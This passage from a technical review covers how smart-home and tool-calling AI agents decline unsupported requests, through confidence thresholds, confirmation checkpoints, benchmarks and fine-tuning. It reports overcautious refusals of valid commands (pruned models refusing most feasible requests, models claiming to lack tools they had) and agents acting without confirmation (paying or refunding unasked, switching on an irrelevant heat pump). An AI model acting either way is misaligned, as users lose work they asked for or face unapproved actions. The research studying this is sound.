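Independent tests of other decision models suggest that this matters. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), calibration error was 2.6% for one model and 26.6% for another, which had an average confidence of 0.51 but was right 78% of the time. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found that none was calibrated on every question. The same model could be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, which a single *T* can't correct.

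Tests of Jev, the commercial model that introduced this type of interface, differ on how well calibrated it is. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) found its probabilities for multiple-choice questions well calibrated on public datasets. Sharma and colleagues found it consistently underconfident on two sets of newly generated questions. Deußer and colleagues could not rule out that Jev had been trained on some of the public data.

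The evidence on offering a "none" option is more encouraging for Trail. Sharma and colleagues removed the correct option from some questions and offered "none of the above". Jev chose it only about half the time, but three models built on Qwen3.5, as Trail's model is, chose it almost always. When the correct option was missing and "none of the above" wasn't offered, Jev was nearly as confident as on ordinary questions. With a model like Jev, a confidence threshold alone would miss many unsupported requests, because without a "none" option all the probability goes to real devices.

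*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier evidence that accuracy and calibration get worse when new data differ from the training data. A confidence threshold chosen on familiar homes may therefore be least reliable in a home with unfamiliar devices.

### Results in familiar and changed homes

Masood and colleagues tested Trail on two sets of requests. The first, Trek-Base, has 14,166 requests from HomeBench, most of which GPT-5 reworded to sound more natural. Its homes also appear in the training data. The second, Trek-Robust, has about 2,000 requests for which the researchers changed the home or its description. An answer counts as correct only if every action and every refusal matches the answer key.

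The table compares Trail with three other systems that use Qwen3.5 4B. The fine-tuned generator was trained on about 22,000 of the adapted HomeBench requests and writes device commands directly. The last column covers the 200 Trek-Robust requests described earlier, which involve a hidden or unknown capability.

| System | Familiar homes (%) | Changed homes (%) | Capability hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
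| Trail | 86.2 | 85.3 | 88.5 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 89.7 | 69.8 | 24.5 |
| Sasha, re-implemented | 46.3 | 46.3 | 63.0 |
| Prompted model | 49.5 | 45.1 | 12.5 |

Trail was slightly less accurate than the generator in familiar homes and much more accurate in changed ones. It was also faster, with a median response time of 0.17 seconds in familiar homes, compared with 0.53 for the generator and 1.8 for Sasha.

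Every correct answer in the last column is a refusal, so a program that always declined would score 100% there. It would score about 43% in familiar homes, based on the number of impossible single requests before the researchers removed faulty ones. Trail's 88.5% is meaningful because Trail also did well overall. The re-implemented Sasha scored only slightly higher in familiar homes than a program that always declined would.

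Trail's lead in changed homes is also narrower than it looks. Trek-Robust has nine categories, and Trail got about 311 more requests right than the generator. Three categories account for 296 of them:

- **Hidden capability (128):** declining was the right answer.
- **State dependence (105):** the answer depended on a device's current setting, as in "2 degrees cooler". Trail does this arithmetic with ordinary code.
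- **New vocabulary (63):** the researchers rewrote the device commands in another format.

In the other six categories, which have about 1,400 requests, Trail got only about 15 more right than the generator. It got 67.0% right when a device had an unfamiliar set of capabilities, compared with the generator's 62.0%, and 68.5% right in newly designed homes, compared with 67.0%. The newly designed homes were harder because they included device types missing from HomeBench and often had several devices of one type in a room. Unfamiliar layouts probably don't explain the low score there. When the researchers retrained Trail on 80 HomeBench homes and tested it on the other 20, it scored 86.0%, the same as with training on all 100.

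Wording also made a large difference. Trail got 99.4% of the original HomeBench requests right, but only 70.3% of those that stated a goal without naming the device. On these, the generator got 77.1% and VCU-LLM, a smaller fine-tuned model that looks up similar requests, got 79.5%. Some of the errors may be harmless. In the example the researchers gave GPT-5 for this style, "Turn off the light in the kitchen" becomes "It is too bright in the kitchen". They left the answer key unchanged, so dimming the light would count as a mistake after a rewording like this one. Still, models most often need a relevance check when a request states only a goal, and Trail has no advantage on those requests.

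The comparison with Sasha is weak evidence about King and colleagues' original system, which ran on GPT-4 instead of a small model. Trail and the generator were also trained on HomeBench requests, unlike Sasha. Comparing Sasha with the prompted model is fairer, because both use the same model without extra training. Sasha's separate check raised correct refusals from 12.5% to 63.0% when the capability was hidden. But Sasha also got fewer of the original HomeBench requests right, 62.0% compared with 78.8%, so some of the gain may come from declining more often in general.

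The experiments also do not show how much the threshold itself helps. Masood and colleagues did not test Trail with a different threshold or without one, and they did not report wrong actions and wrong refusals separately. The fine-tuning or the "none" option could account for much of the result.

### How cautious to be

The right threshold depends on what is at stake. The following calculation illustrates this with invented values.

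Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right, *B* the benefit if it is, and *H* the harm if it is not. Declining is worth 0. The expected value of acting is

> pB − (1 − p)H

Acting is better than declining when this is above 0, which means

> p > H / (B + H)

For a lamp, suppose *B* = 4 and *H* = 1, since a wrongly lit lamp is a minor nuisance. The system should act if *p* is above 1/5, or 0.20. For a door lock with the same benefit and *H* = 50, the threshold is 50/54, or about 0.93. If the three levels have equal probabilities, each would need to be about 0.975 to reach that threshold.

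Using one threshold of 0.27 for every device implies that *H*/*B* = 0.27/0.73, so a wrong action would do only about 37% as much harm as a right action does good. That is reasonable for a lamp but not for a lock. With the lock's values, acting at *p* = 0.27 has an expected value of about −35.

Masood and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.27 using validation requests but do not say what they optimised. If they optimised accuracy, a low threshold is unsurprising. Suppose the best action has a 0.35 probability of being correct, there is a 0.45 chance that the user meant another device, and there is a 0.20 chance that no device fits. Acting is then correct 35% of the time and declining only 20%, because declining counts as correct only when no device fits. A wrong action scores zero, the same as a wrong refusal, so guessing gives the higher expected score.

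*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to written tests of language models. To make a model answer only when it is at least 90% sure, a test can give 1 point for a right answer and deduct 9 for a wrong one. The paper describes penalties based on real-world harm as ideal but impractical, since harm depends on the application and the users. Such penalties are easier to set in a smart home, because the device list shows whether a command goes to a lamp or a lock.

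Trail picks a device and an operation before it applies the threshold, so a developer could set a different threshold for each operation. One threshold per device might be too coarse, because unlocking a front door by mistake is usually worse than locking it by mistake.

### When to ask the user

The system can also ask a question, such as "Shall I unlock the front door?" Let *k* be the value lost by interrupting the user. If the user always answers correctly, the system gains *B* with probability *p* and does no harm otherwise, so asking is worth *pB* − *k*.

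Asking is better than declining if *p* is above *k*/*B*, and better than acting if *p* is below 1 − *k*/*H*. It is therefore the best choice when

> k/B < p < 1 − k/H

With *k* = 0.5, the ranges are:

| Best choice | Lamp | Door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | *p* below 0.125 | *p* below 0.125 |
| Ask | 0.125 to 0.50 | 0.125 to 0.99 |
| Act | *p* above 0.50 | *p* above 0.99 |

The range exists only if *k* is less than *BH*/(*B* + *H*), which is 0.8 for the lamp and 3.7 for the lock. If the penalty for an interruption, *k*, is 1, the system should never ask about the lamp, but it should ask about the lock whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.98.

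This makes questions look safer than they are, because people sometimes say yes without listening. If users approve one in ten wrong proposals, *p* must be above about 0.61, up from 0.125, for asking about the lock to be better than declining. Asking too often could make this worse by teaching people to agree out of habit.

All these rules also depend on accurate probabilities. Sharma and colleagues tested a similar rule on phishing emails, treating a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule flags any email that the model gives more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack. Because Jev was underconfident that legitimate emails were safe, it flagged 498 of 500. An underconfident model with a threshold of 0.93 could decline almost every request to operate a lock.

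In another test, with support tickets, using the probabilities this way doubled the cost of Jev's decisions compared with taking its top answer. But it cut the cost by 44% for a 4B model built on Qwen3.5, whose top answers were often wrong. So a developer would need to try the rule on real requests before relying on it.

### Two earlier systems for robots

Multiplying probabilities to choose an action has a precedent in robotics. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan for a kitchen robot with a fixed set of skills, such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan multiplies two numbers for each skill:

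- **Usefulness:** a language model estimates how likely the skill is to be the right next step.
- **Feasibility:** a second model, trained on the robot's own attempts, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation.

The robot carries out the skill with the highest product and repeats the process until "done" has the highest score. In a test kitchen, the robot chose correct plans for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% successfully. Without the feasibility estimate, the share of correct plans fell to 67%.

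SayCan ranks skills but sets no minimum score, so if the best skill's relevance and feasibility scores multiply to 0.03 and the next skill's to 0.02, the robot carries out the first. It can stop by choosing "done", but it has no way to report that it can't help. A high feasibility score doesn't show that a skill fits the request either, since a robot may be very likely to succeed at picking up an apple that the user didn't ask for.

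*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that can ask a person for help instead of acting. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo discards options below a cutoff, acts if exactly one remains, and otherwise asks a person.

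The researchers set the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. They collected 400 of them. In the basic version of the method, for a target of 85%, the cutoff is the highest value that the correct option's probability reached in 341 of the 400 examples. If the cutoff is 0.10 and a new request produces probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, only the first two options reach it, so the robot asks which one the person wants.

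The method guarantees that the correct option survives the cutoff in at least 85% of new cases. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the system then asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, the system chose correct plans 87% of the time with both PaLM 2 and the weaker GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. Many of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so it would probably ask for help less often with everyday requests.

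The guarantee covers task completion only under several assumptions:

- New requests come from the same mix of situations as the examples.
- The person answers questions correctly.
- The text given to the model describes the relevant objects accurately.
- The robot can physically carry out the chosen action.

Ren and colleagues name the last two as the main limitations. In the kitchen test, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76% of tasks. A later system, *LBAP* (2024), adds a feasibility estimate, much like SayCan's, to bring confidence closer to actual success.

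In a smart home, the first assumption would be hard to maintain, because people buy new devices and change how they phrase requests. The guarantee is also an average over all requests, so if 10% of them were unsupported, a system could get every unsupported request wrong and still meet a target of 85%. A developer who wanted a guarantee about unsupported requests would have to collect enough of them to set a separate cutoff.

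### A checkpoint that does not use confidence

For some commands, even an accurate probability of 0.99 isn't enough. A system may be almost certain that a user wants the front door unlocked and still need permission. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a checkpoint that runs just before each tool call and looks for unmet conditions instead of low confidence. It covers three kinds of gap, which a smart home can illustrate:

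| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A command to set the heating gives no temperature | Clarification: ask for the missing value |
| Unconfirmed state | The garage door may not have closed | Verification: check a limited number of times, then hand over to a person |
| Missing permission | The next command would unlock the front door | Name the exact action and request approval, or hand over to a person |

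Each pause also leaves a record of what was missing. The checkpoint runs in ordinary software outside the model, so the model can't skip it. A separate language model, which has no access to the main model's instructions or reasoning, judges whether the user has given permission.

The researchers tested this on simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. The agent should have stopped in 120 cases and had everything it needed in 24. Across seven models, the checkpoint stopped the agent in 88% to 91% of the 120 cases and let it finish 75% to 92% of the 24. Without any safety policy, the agent stopped in only 51% to 80% of the 120 cases.

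Instructions alone had unpredictable effects. When the prompt told GPT-4o to avoid guessing and to check before sensitive actions, the share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 79% to 4%, or one task out of 24. With the checkpoint, it rose to 92%. However, the checkpoint version also told the model not to ask again once the user had agreed. That instruction may explain much of the recovery, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the checkpoint's.

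The checkpoint starts from a tool the agent has already chosen, so it doesn't replace a relevance check. Like DS-IA's verifier, it would let the loudspeaker command through. The checkpoint is more useful for the lock, where it could require approval for every unlock command and leave lamps to the confidence threshold.

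## Teaching models to decline with examples and training

Thresholds and checkpoints leave the model's own behavior unchanged. A developer can also try to change that behavior by putting worked examples in the prompt or by training the model on requests it should decline. Most of the smart-home evidence on both methods comes from HomeBench, the test set that Jin and colleagues used for DS-IA and Masood and colleagues adapted for Trail.

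### Possible, impossible and mixed instructions

Li and colleagues published HomeBench in May 2025. They simulated 100 homes with 12 kinds of room and 15 types of device, and generated more than 170,000 instructions. They started from machine commands and had GPT-3.5 turn each one into something a person might say. They made the impossible instructions in the same way, using commands that called for missing devices or functions.

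The instructions fall into five types, shown here with their numbers in the test data:

| Type | Number | Example | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, possible | 6,187 | Put the balcony light at half brightness | `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` |
| One action, impossible | 6,765 | "Pause the media player in the living room" | `error_input` |
| Several actions, all possible | 245 | Cool the guest bedroom, set the foyer light to 50 and turn up the study dehumidifier | Three commands |
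| Several actions, all impossible | 97 | Adjust a humidifier, a media player and a curtain that the home doesn't have | `error_input` three times |
| Several actions, mixed | 4,072 | Five actions, two of them impossible | Three commands, and `error_input` twice |

The prompt contained the full device list and explained when to use `error_input`, so every model had an explicit way to decline.

### Four examples in the prompt

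Li and colleagues tested 13 models with this prompt, then again with four worked examples added. Each example paired an instruction with its correct output. The table gives the percentage of instructions for which the whole output was right, without and then with the examples:

| Model | One action, possible | One action, impossible | Several, all impossible | All instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
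| GPT-4o | 46.7 → 74.3 | 79.1 → 87.1 | 0.0 → 61.9 | 48.1 → 66.9 |
| o3-mini | 27.6 → 83.8 | 45.4 → 88.4 | 0.0 → 64.0 | 27.7 → 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.4 → 67.0 | 0.0 → 14.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.3 → 77.2 | 14.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 3.1 | 20.4 → 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42.9 → 82.3 | 11.5 → 35.8 | 1.0 → 6.2 | 20.1 → 44.6 |

The paper's abstract highlights GPT-4o's 0% success rate on instructions with several impossible parts. This measure is strict because the model must get every part right to succeed. GPT-4o's F1 score, which gives credit for individual parts, was already 55%.

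These two scores are an odd pair. The instructions have 2.3 parts on average, so a model that judged each part separately and was right 55% of the time would still get about a quarter of them completely right (0.55^2.3 ≈ 0.25). A likelier explanation is that GPT-4o often refused correctly but wrote `error_input` once for the whole instruction, when the answer key wanted it once per part. A single `error_input` has a precision of 1, since everything in the output is correct, and a recall of 1/2.3, or 0.435, since most of the required outputs are missing:

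> F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.435) / (1 + 0.435) ≈ 0.61

That is close to GPT-4o's score. This is an inference from the numbers, but it would also explain why the examples helped so much. One of them was a mixed instruction whose answer contained `error_input` twice, which shows the model the rule. With the examples, GPT-4o got 60 of the 97 instructions right. In a real home, one refusal would have had the same effect as three.

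The examples helped Qwen2.5 7B write commands much more than they helped it decline impossible ones. Its score more than doubled on single possible commands but rose only from 0% to 14.1% on impossible ones. A larger model isn't necessarily better at declining. With examples, Qwen2.5 72B beat the 32B version on possible commands but declined only about half as many impossible ones.

Li and colleagues also added the examples one at a time. A single example of a possible command raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on such commands from 30% to 73%, but with four examples of different types the score fell to 67%. They suspect that the examples lack necessary context. One example answers "Turn on the light in the living room" with `error_input`, but the prompt omits that home's device list, so nothing shows why the request was impossible. Including the tool in an example doesn't always help. When Liu and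 colleagues tried a complete example, Qwen3 8B made wrong calls more often.

The models behind these scores date from 2024 and early 2025. By late 2026, the prompted Qwen3.5 4B in Masood and colleagues' comparison got 78.8% of HomeBench's original requests right, more than o3-mini's 74.4%, though the two models were tested on different selections of requests. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used HomeBench in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* They trained an agent built on Qwen3.5 9B that beat the larger GLM-5.3 by 4.9 points. But that comparison covers only instructions whose parts are all possible, so it doesn't show how well the agent declines impossible requests.

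### When the model sees only part of the home

A HomeBench prompt with the full device list has more than 3,000 tokens, but most instructions concern only a few devices. Li and colleagues tried to shorten the prompt by retrieval. Software compared each instruction with a description of every room and gave a Qwen model only the rooms that seemed most similar, with a minimum of three.

The model then did better on impossible instructions but worse on possible ones, because the retrieved text often lacked the device information it needed. For about three quarters of single-device instructions, the text contained nothing useful about the device. For instructions with several devices, it contained nothing useful in 46% of cases and left out some of what was needed in another 47%. For example, when asked to set the balcony light to 50, the model output `error_input`, which was reasonable because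 its input no longer included a balcony light.

Leaving rooms out doesn't harm the handling of impossible instructions, because the home never had the requested device. A poorly informed check declines more often, so it would look better on a test with only impossible requests.

This problem can affect any system that narrows the device list before the relevance check. Sasha avoids it by checking the names of all the devices first and filtering them afterwards. In HomeBench, looking up the room by name would probably have worked better than a similarity search, because the instructions usually mention the room. "Help me cool off" doesn't mention one, so a check on that request needs the whole list.

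### Valid commands that GPT-4o rejected

Even with four examples, GPT-4o failed on 1,593 of the 6,187 single possible commands. Li and colleagues sorted these failures by cause:

- **Wrong rejections (805):** in one example, the bedroom light was off and the user wanted it at 50%. GPT-4o output `error_input`, apparently treating a light that was off as one it couldn't use.
- **Format errors (668):** GPT-4o wrote the right command with a small deviation, such as quotation marks around a setting.
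- **Overlooked information (120):** for instance, the user asked for a relative change in volume, and GPT-4o miscalculated it from the current level.

GPT-4o therefore rejected 13% of the commands that the home could carry out. It also got 13% of single impossible instructions wrong (873 of 6,765). Li and colleagues attribute all of these errors to the model overlooking something on the list. In one case, it wrote a command for an air purifier in a store room that had none.

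The format errors are less serious than the others, because the software that receives the commands could strip out stray quotation marks. If all the format errors counted as successes, GPT-4o's score on single possible commands would rise from 74% to 85%. The wrong rejections would remain, and households would notice these most, because the system would reject a request to brighten a light that the home has.

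### Training on HomeBench itself

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on HomeBench's 138,917 training instructions using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o with four examples on every type of instruction. It got more than 87% of single impossible instructions right, compared with 14% for the same model with examples and no training. It stayed below 70% on instructions with several possible parts and on those that mixed possible and impossible parts.

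The researchers tested the model on two device types that were not in its training data, beds and pet feeders, to find out whether it had memorised HomeBench's devices. Its scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the model uses the home's device list, because it could not have learned from training whether a particular home has a pet feeder.

But only the devices were new. The device lists had the same format as in training, and impossible instructions still named a device or function missing from the list. Masood and colleagues' test also changed layouts, vocabulary and descriptions of capabilities, and a fine-tuned generator lost about 20 points.

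### Adding refusals to general tool training

Developers of software agents face the same problem with tools of every kind. Many measure it with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test whose "irrelevance" category contains requests that none of the available tools fit, so the model should call none.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hammer* that fine-tuning small models on 60,000 function-calling examples improved their calls but made them worse at recognising when no function fits. They took 7,500 of the examples, removed the correct function from each list and changed the answer to an empty one. To find the right proportion of these refusals, they trained a 1.5B model on 10,000 examples with varying shares of them. A larger share made the model better at recognising when no function fits but reduced its accuracy on calls. The overall score peaked at a share of about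 10%, though they expect the best share to vary with the model and data.

Their other change was function masking. During training, they replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings so that the model had to rely on the written descriptions. Names can mislead, since a function called `parse_data` might read one file format in one system and a different format in another. When the researchers scrambled the names in a test, an earlier model's accuracy dropped sharply, while Hammer's dropped much less.

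It is unclear whether this training made Hammer better at declining. On the leaderboard, Hammer 7B correctly made a call in 93% of cases where a function fitted, compared with 80% for xLAM 7B, an earlier model trained for function calling. But Hammer declined in only 73% of cases where no function fitted, while xLAM declined in 80%. The two models started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

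Masking would also be hard to apply in a smart home. A HomeBench device list has names, settings and functions but no descriptions, so a model given a random string in place of `kitchen.light` would have to guess from the settings that the device was a light. A developer would need to write the descriptions first. They could be useful even without masking, for example to record that the robot vacuum is for dry floors only.

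*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) compares two ways of teaching refusals. Its test gives a model four options: call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. Answering directly is always wrong, because every question needs a tool. The questions that the model can't answer are deliberately related to the available tools. For example, a user asks for a student's grades when the only tool searches student records.

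In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the correct response. In preference training, as in Yin and colleagues' remedy, it learned to favour that response over a wrong one. The researchers applied both to models with 4B and 8B parameters, and compared them with a baseline trained on existing tool data:

| Model and training | Declines when no tool fits (%) | Feasible calls correct (%) | Calls an invented tool when it has none (%) |
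|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 41.1 | 57.9 | 16 |
| 4B, supervised | 67.5 | 51.7 | 4.3 |
| 4B, preference | 77.4 | 54.0 | 1.9 |
| 8B, baseline | 36.3 | 62.2 | 19 |
| 8B, supervised | 61.0 | 57.5 | 7.0 |
| 8B, preference | 78.1 | 62.5 | 1.2 |

The first two columns come from the Berkeley leaderboard. Supervised training lowered each model's score on feasible calls by about five or six points. Preference training produced more correct refusals and lowered that score less, and it did not lower it at all for the 8B model.

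The method may not fully explain the better result, because the data differed too. A larger share of the preference examples had a tool call as the right answer. Ross and colleagues also added an equal number of pairs that taught the model to favour a correct call over a damaged one, to protect its ability to call tools. Supervised training on similarly balanced data might have done better than it did here.

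The 8B result shows that a model can learn to decline more without losing useful calls. Elsewhere, training has often made the model more cautious overall. In *HobbyLM* (2026), a model with 500 million parameters declined 91% of irrelevant requests, up from 15%, after a change in training data, but its accuracy on simple calls fell from 22.7% to 0.7%. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Training raised one 3B model's correct abstentions from 36% to 89%, but the model then attempted only 44% of the questions it could have answered.

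Training data without refusals can make a model less likely to decline. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) describes a small model whose rate of correct refusals in English fell from 62% to 31% after training on tool conversations. A filter had removed every conversation in which the assistant was offered tools and didn't use them. The paper gives this as the likely cause but reports no retraining to test it.

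### What happens when developers shrink the model

A model that runs on a device in the home has to be small. Pruning shrinks a model by removing layers, or parts of layers, that seem to contribute little. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a study from Amazon published in September 2026, measured the effect on four Qwen models. After pruning, the researchers retrained each model on about 50,000 smart-home examples, a third of them from HomeBench.

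Before pruning, Qwen3 4B refused 7.7% of the HomeBench requests that the home could carry out. After pruning removed half of the model, it refused 56.2% with one method and 80.8% with another. The two pruned versions correctly took no action on 86.8% and 99.9% of impossible requests, respectively. A developer who tested only impossible requests would have considered the second version almost perfect.

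The researchers suggest that refusing is easier than writing a command. A command needs the right device, function and value, while a refusal is always the same short string. Some of their other results fit this explanation. At 50% pruning, ordinary models kept the general form of a command better than its details. They had lost more accuracy in choosing the device than the operation (24.2 points against 21.1), and more in choosing a value than the setting it applied to (20.7 against 14.5).

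Scores fell most on mixed requests, by about 10 points for every additional 10% of pruning, compared with about 8 for simple commands. Mixed requests are difficult because the model has to carry out one part and refuse another.

Light pruning did little damage. At 10%, seven of the eight combinations of ordinary model and method that the researchers tried lost less than 0.6 points. Their largest model has many "experts", only a few of which process each token, and removing 70% of the experts caused no significant loss.

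Although the average stayed stable, the large model's result changed at least once across all pruning levels for 14% of HomeBench requests and 34% of mixed ones. Some of this instability existed before pruning. When the researchers ran the unpruned model three times with random sampling, its results were inconsistent on 18% of mixed requests.

### A general check or a familiar cue

A model that declines well after training may have learned to ask whether anything on the list serves the goal. It may also have learned a narrower cue, such as that a named device is missing. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, ran the most direct test of this. They trained Qwen3 4B on several versions of a dataset for office tasks and tool use, then measured how often it declined the Berkeley leaderboard's irrelevant requests:

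| Training data | Declined (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8 |
| Tool use, with stock refusals filtered out | 75.0 |
| The same, plus 299 tasks whose necessary tool was missing | 75.0 |
| The same as the second row, plus 1,500 "near misses" | 89.6 |

In a near miss, the model has tools from the right subject area that can't do what the user wants. The leaderboard's irrelevant requests are often near misses. After the ordinary tool training, the model responded to a compound interest question by calling a mortgage calculator.

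Training on the 299 tasks with a missing tool raised the model's success rate from 19% to 58% when a user asked it to reply to an email from someone who had never sent one. But it did not teach the model to decline when something was present but unsuitable.

The stock refusals are evidence of even shallower learning, in which the model picked up the wording of a refusal without the reason for it. An earlier version of the dataset included about 780 conversations with phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". The model trained on it answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, and in 255 of those it claimed not to have the tool it had just received.

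Other fine-tuned models also fail when a tool nearly fits the request. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), three models each made between 6 and 17 wrong calls on 240 irrelevant requests, always to a tool that overlapped with the request in its name or parameters. One model called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas. This resembles structural alignment bias, which Liu and colleagues reduced by adjusting a model's attention instead of its training data.

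This evidence suggests that models learn cues from training that work for new devices but much less reliably for new reasons to decline. HomeBench's impossible instructions name a device or function that isn't on the list. A model trained on them would probably decline a request for a missing air conditioner, but there is little reason to expect it to decline "stop cleaning" in a home with a loudspeaker, because that request names no device and the loudspeaker is on the list. Running a HomeBench-trained model on King and colleagues' 40 commands would test this.

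Near-miss training examples for home devices would be easy to write. The request "stop cleaning" could appear once with a robot vacuum on the device list, where the model should issue a command, and once with only a loudspeaker, where it should refuse. Including both versions would also discourage the model from learning to refuse everything.

Even near-miss training could make a model less likely to ask before acting. When Kovalenko and Redchych tested models with an unfamiliar online shop, the original model paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks. It did so 24 times after ordinary tool training and 64 times after near-miss training. They suggest that contrasting "this tool fits, so call it" with "this tool doesn't fit, so decline" made the model more decisive about calling tools and less inclined to ask first. A model trained this way to leave the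 loudspeaker alone might also become quicker to unlock the door, which is a reason to enforce confirmation for locks in software outside the model.

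## Tests in simulated homes

HomeBench scores a model by comparing its output with a reference answer. This works better for "turn on the kitchen light", which has one right command, than for "the kitchen feels stuffy", where a fan or an air purifier might help equally well. The comparison also covers only the final text, so it can't show what a system did before it refused.

In a simulated home, the model acts as an agent that can list the devices in a room, read their settings, send commands and see the results. Test software then checks the state of the devices rather than the model's text, and accepts any series of commands that produced the right outcome. It could also confirm that a declined request left every device unchanged, which would catch an agent that turned on the wrong heater before declining. Three recent tests use such simulators, but none runs this check on impossible requests.

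### Six kinds of request in two versions

*SimuHome* has 600 episodes, each with its own home and request. Its 17 types of device follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate and operate. Each room's temperature, light level, humidity and air quality change as the devices run.

The episodes cover six kinds of request. Each kind has 50 episodes that the home can meet and 50 that it can't, for these reasons:

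- **Question about a device:** the device isn't in the room. For example, the user asks which modes a non-existent bathroom fan has.
- **Indirect need:** the user complains of discomfort, but the relevant devices are already at their limit. In some episodes, the device that would help is missing.
- **Direct command:** the device isn't in the room.
- **Timed action:** the user gives two times that disagree, or is wrong about the current time.
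- **Action tied to another device:** the user is wrong about when, say, the washing machine finishes.
- **Coordinated finish:** the user sets a deadline that at least one device can't meet.

The researchers created each obstacle before the request. To make a device missing, they generated a home without it. GPT-5 mini then wrote the request from a record of the goal, and two graduate students reviewed the whole set.

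For most feasible requests, the simulator checks the final state of the home. The agent must also have looked up the room's devices first, so a lucky guess fails. For infeasible requests, a language model judges whether the agent recognised the problem and explained it, based on the request, the recorded obstacle, and the agent's steps and reply. The verdict is the majority of three votes. On a sample of 70 episodes, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.83 out of 1.

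### How the models scored

The researchers tested 16 models and fine-tuned copies of two of them. The table gives success rates on feasible episodes, then on infeasible ones. The averages, calculated from the published scores, cover all 18 models.

| Request | Average of 18 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a device | 71 / 59 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 94 |
| Indirect need | 38 / 30 | 44 / 44 | 80 / 50 |
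| Direct command | 51 / 50 | 84 / 88 | 86 / 92 |
| Timed action | 18 / 23 | 50 / 12 | 60 / 100 |
| Action tied to another device | 21 / 19 | 46 / 34 | 72 / 92 |
| Coordinated finish | 15 / 16 | 34 / 32 | 56 / 44 |

The best models handle commands for missing devices about as well as commands they can carry out. Indirect needs are much harder, and no model got more than 56% of the infeasible ones right. Of the six kinds of request, infeasible indirect needs are the closest to "help me cool off" in a home with only lights.

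The researchers found that in 23 of its 28 failures on infeasible indirect needs, GPT-4.1 had detected the problem but then responded wrongly. In one, the user wanted the kitchen warmer and the kitchen had no heat pump, so GPT-4.1 switched on the one in the living room. This could not have helped, because a device in the simulator affects only its own room. With timed actions, however, GPT-4.1 missed the contradiction in 40 of 44 failures.

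A better relevance check would therefore do little to prevent many of the heat-pump mistakes, because the agent had already found that no device fitted. It needed a rule that stopped it from acting after that. The prompt included similar rules for agents to state explicitly when a device didn't exist and to stop if the times in a request conflicted. It had no such rule for devices already at their limit, which may explain part of the low scores on indirect needs.

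State checks are sometimes wrong too. GPT-4.1 dimmed lights gradually over two or three seconds, and the simulator measured the brightness before the dimming had finished. With a three-second delay before the measurement, GPT-4.1's score on feasible indirect needs rose from 44% to 62%.

GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on most kinds of request but was slow. It took an average of 54 seconds to handle a command for a missing device, compared with 9 seconds for GPT-4.1, and scored higher on these commands by only two episodes in 50.

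### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 204 episodes that GPT-5.1 had solved, half of them infeasible. The episodes were new, but came from the same generator as the test. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points:

| Request | Gemma 3 4B, feasible | Gemma 3 4B, infeasible | Qwen3 32B, feasible | Qwen3 32B, infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
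| Question about a device | +8 | +26 | 0 | +22 |
| Indirect need | +10 | +8 | +2 | +2 |
| Direct command | −4 | +22 | +6 | +6 |
| Timed action | +4 | +2 | +8 | +18 |
| Action tied to another device | +2 | 0 | +6 | +2 |
| Coordinated finish | 0 | −2 | −4 | +8 |
| Average | +3 | +9 | +3 | +10 |

Performance on infeasible requests improved about three times as much as performance on feasible ones. The researchers think this is because refusals share a pattern (inspect the home, then decline), while every feasible schedule needs its own calculation. Neither model became generally over-cautious, unlike several models trained to refuse in other studies. Including equal numbers of feasible and infeasible examples may have helped.

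Both models improved a lot on questions about missing devices, but Qwen3 32B improved by only one episode in 50 on infeasible indirect needs. It seems to have learned to check for a named device more than to check whether anything in the room could help. This fits the evidence from HomeBench and office tools that training often teaches models to rely on a narrow cue.

### Scoring the reason for a refusal

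An agent can decline a request correctly by luck, or because it declines most requests. Checking its reason helps to distinguish these cases from a refusal based on the home's devices. OmniSmartHome, published by Jung and colleagues in September 2026, sets out the most detailed rules for this check.

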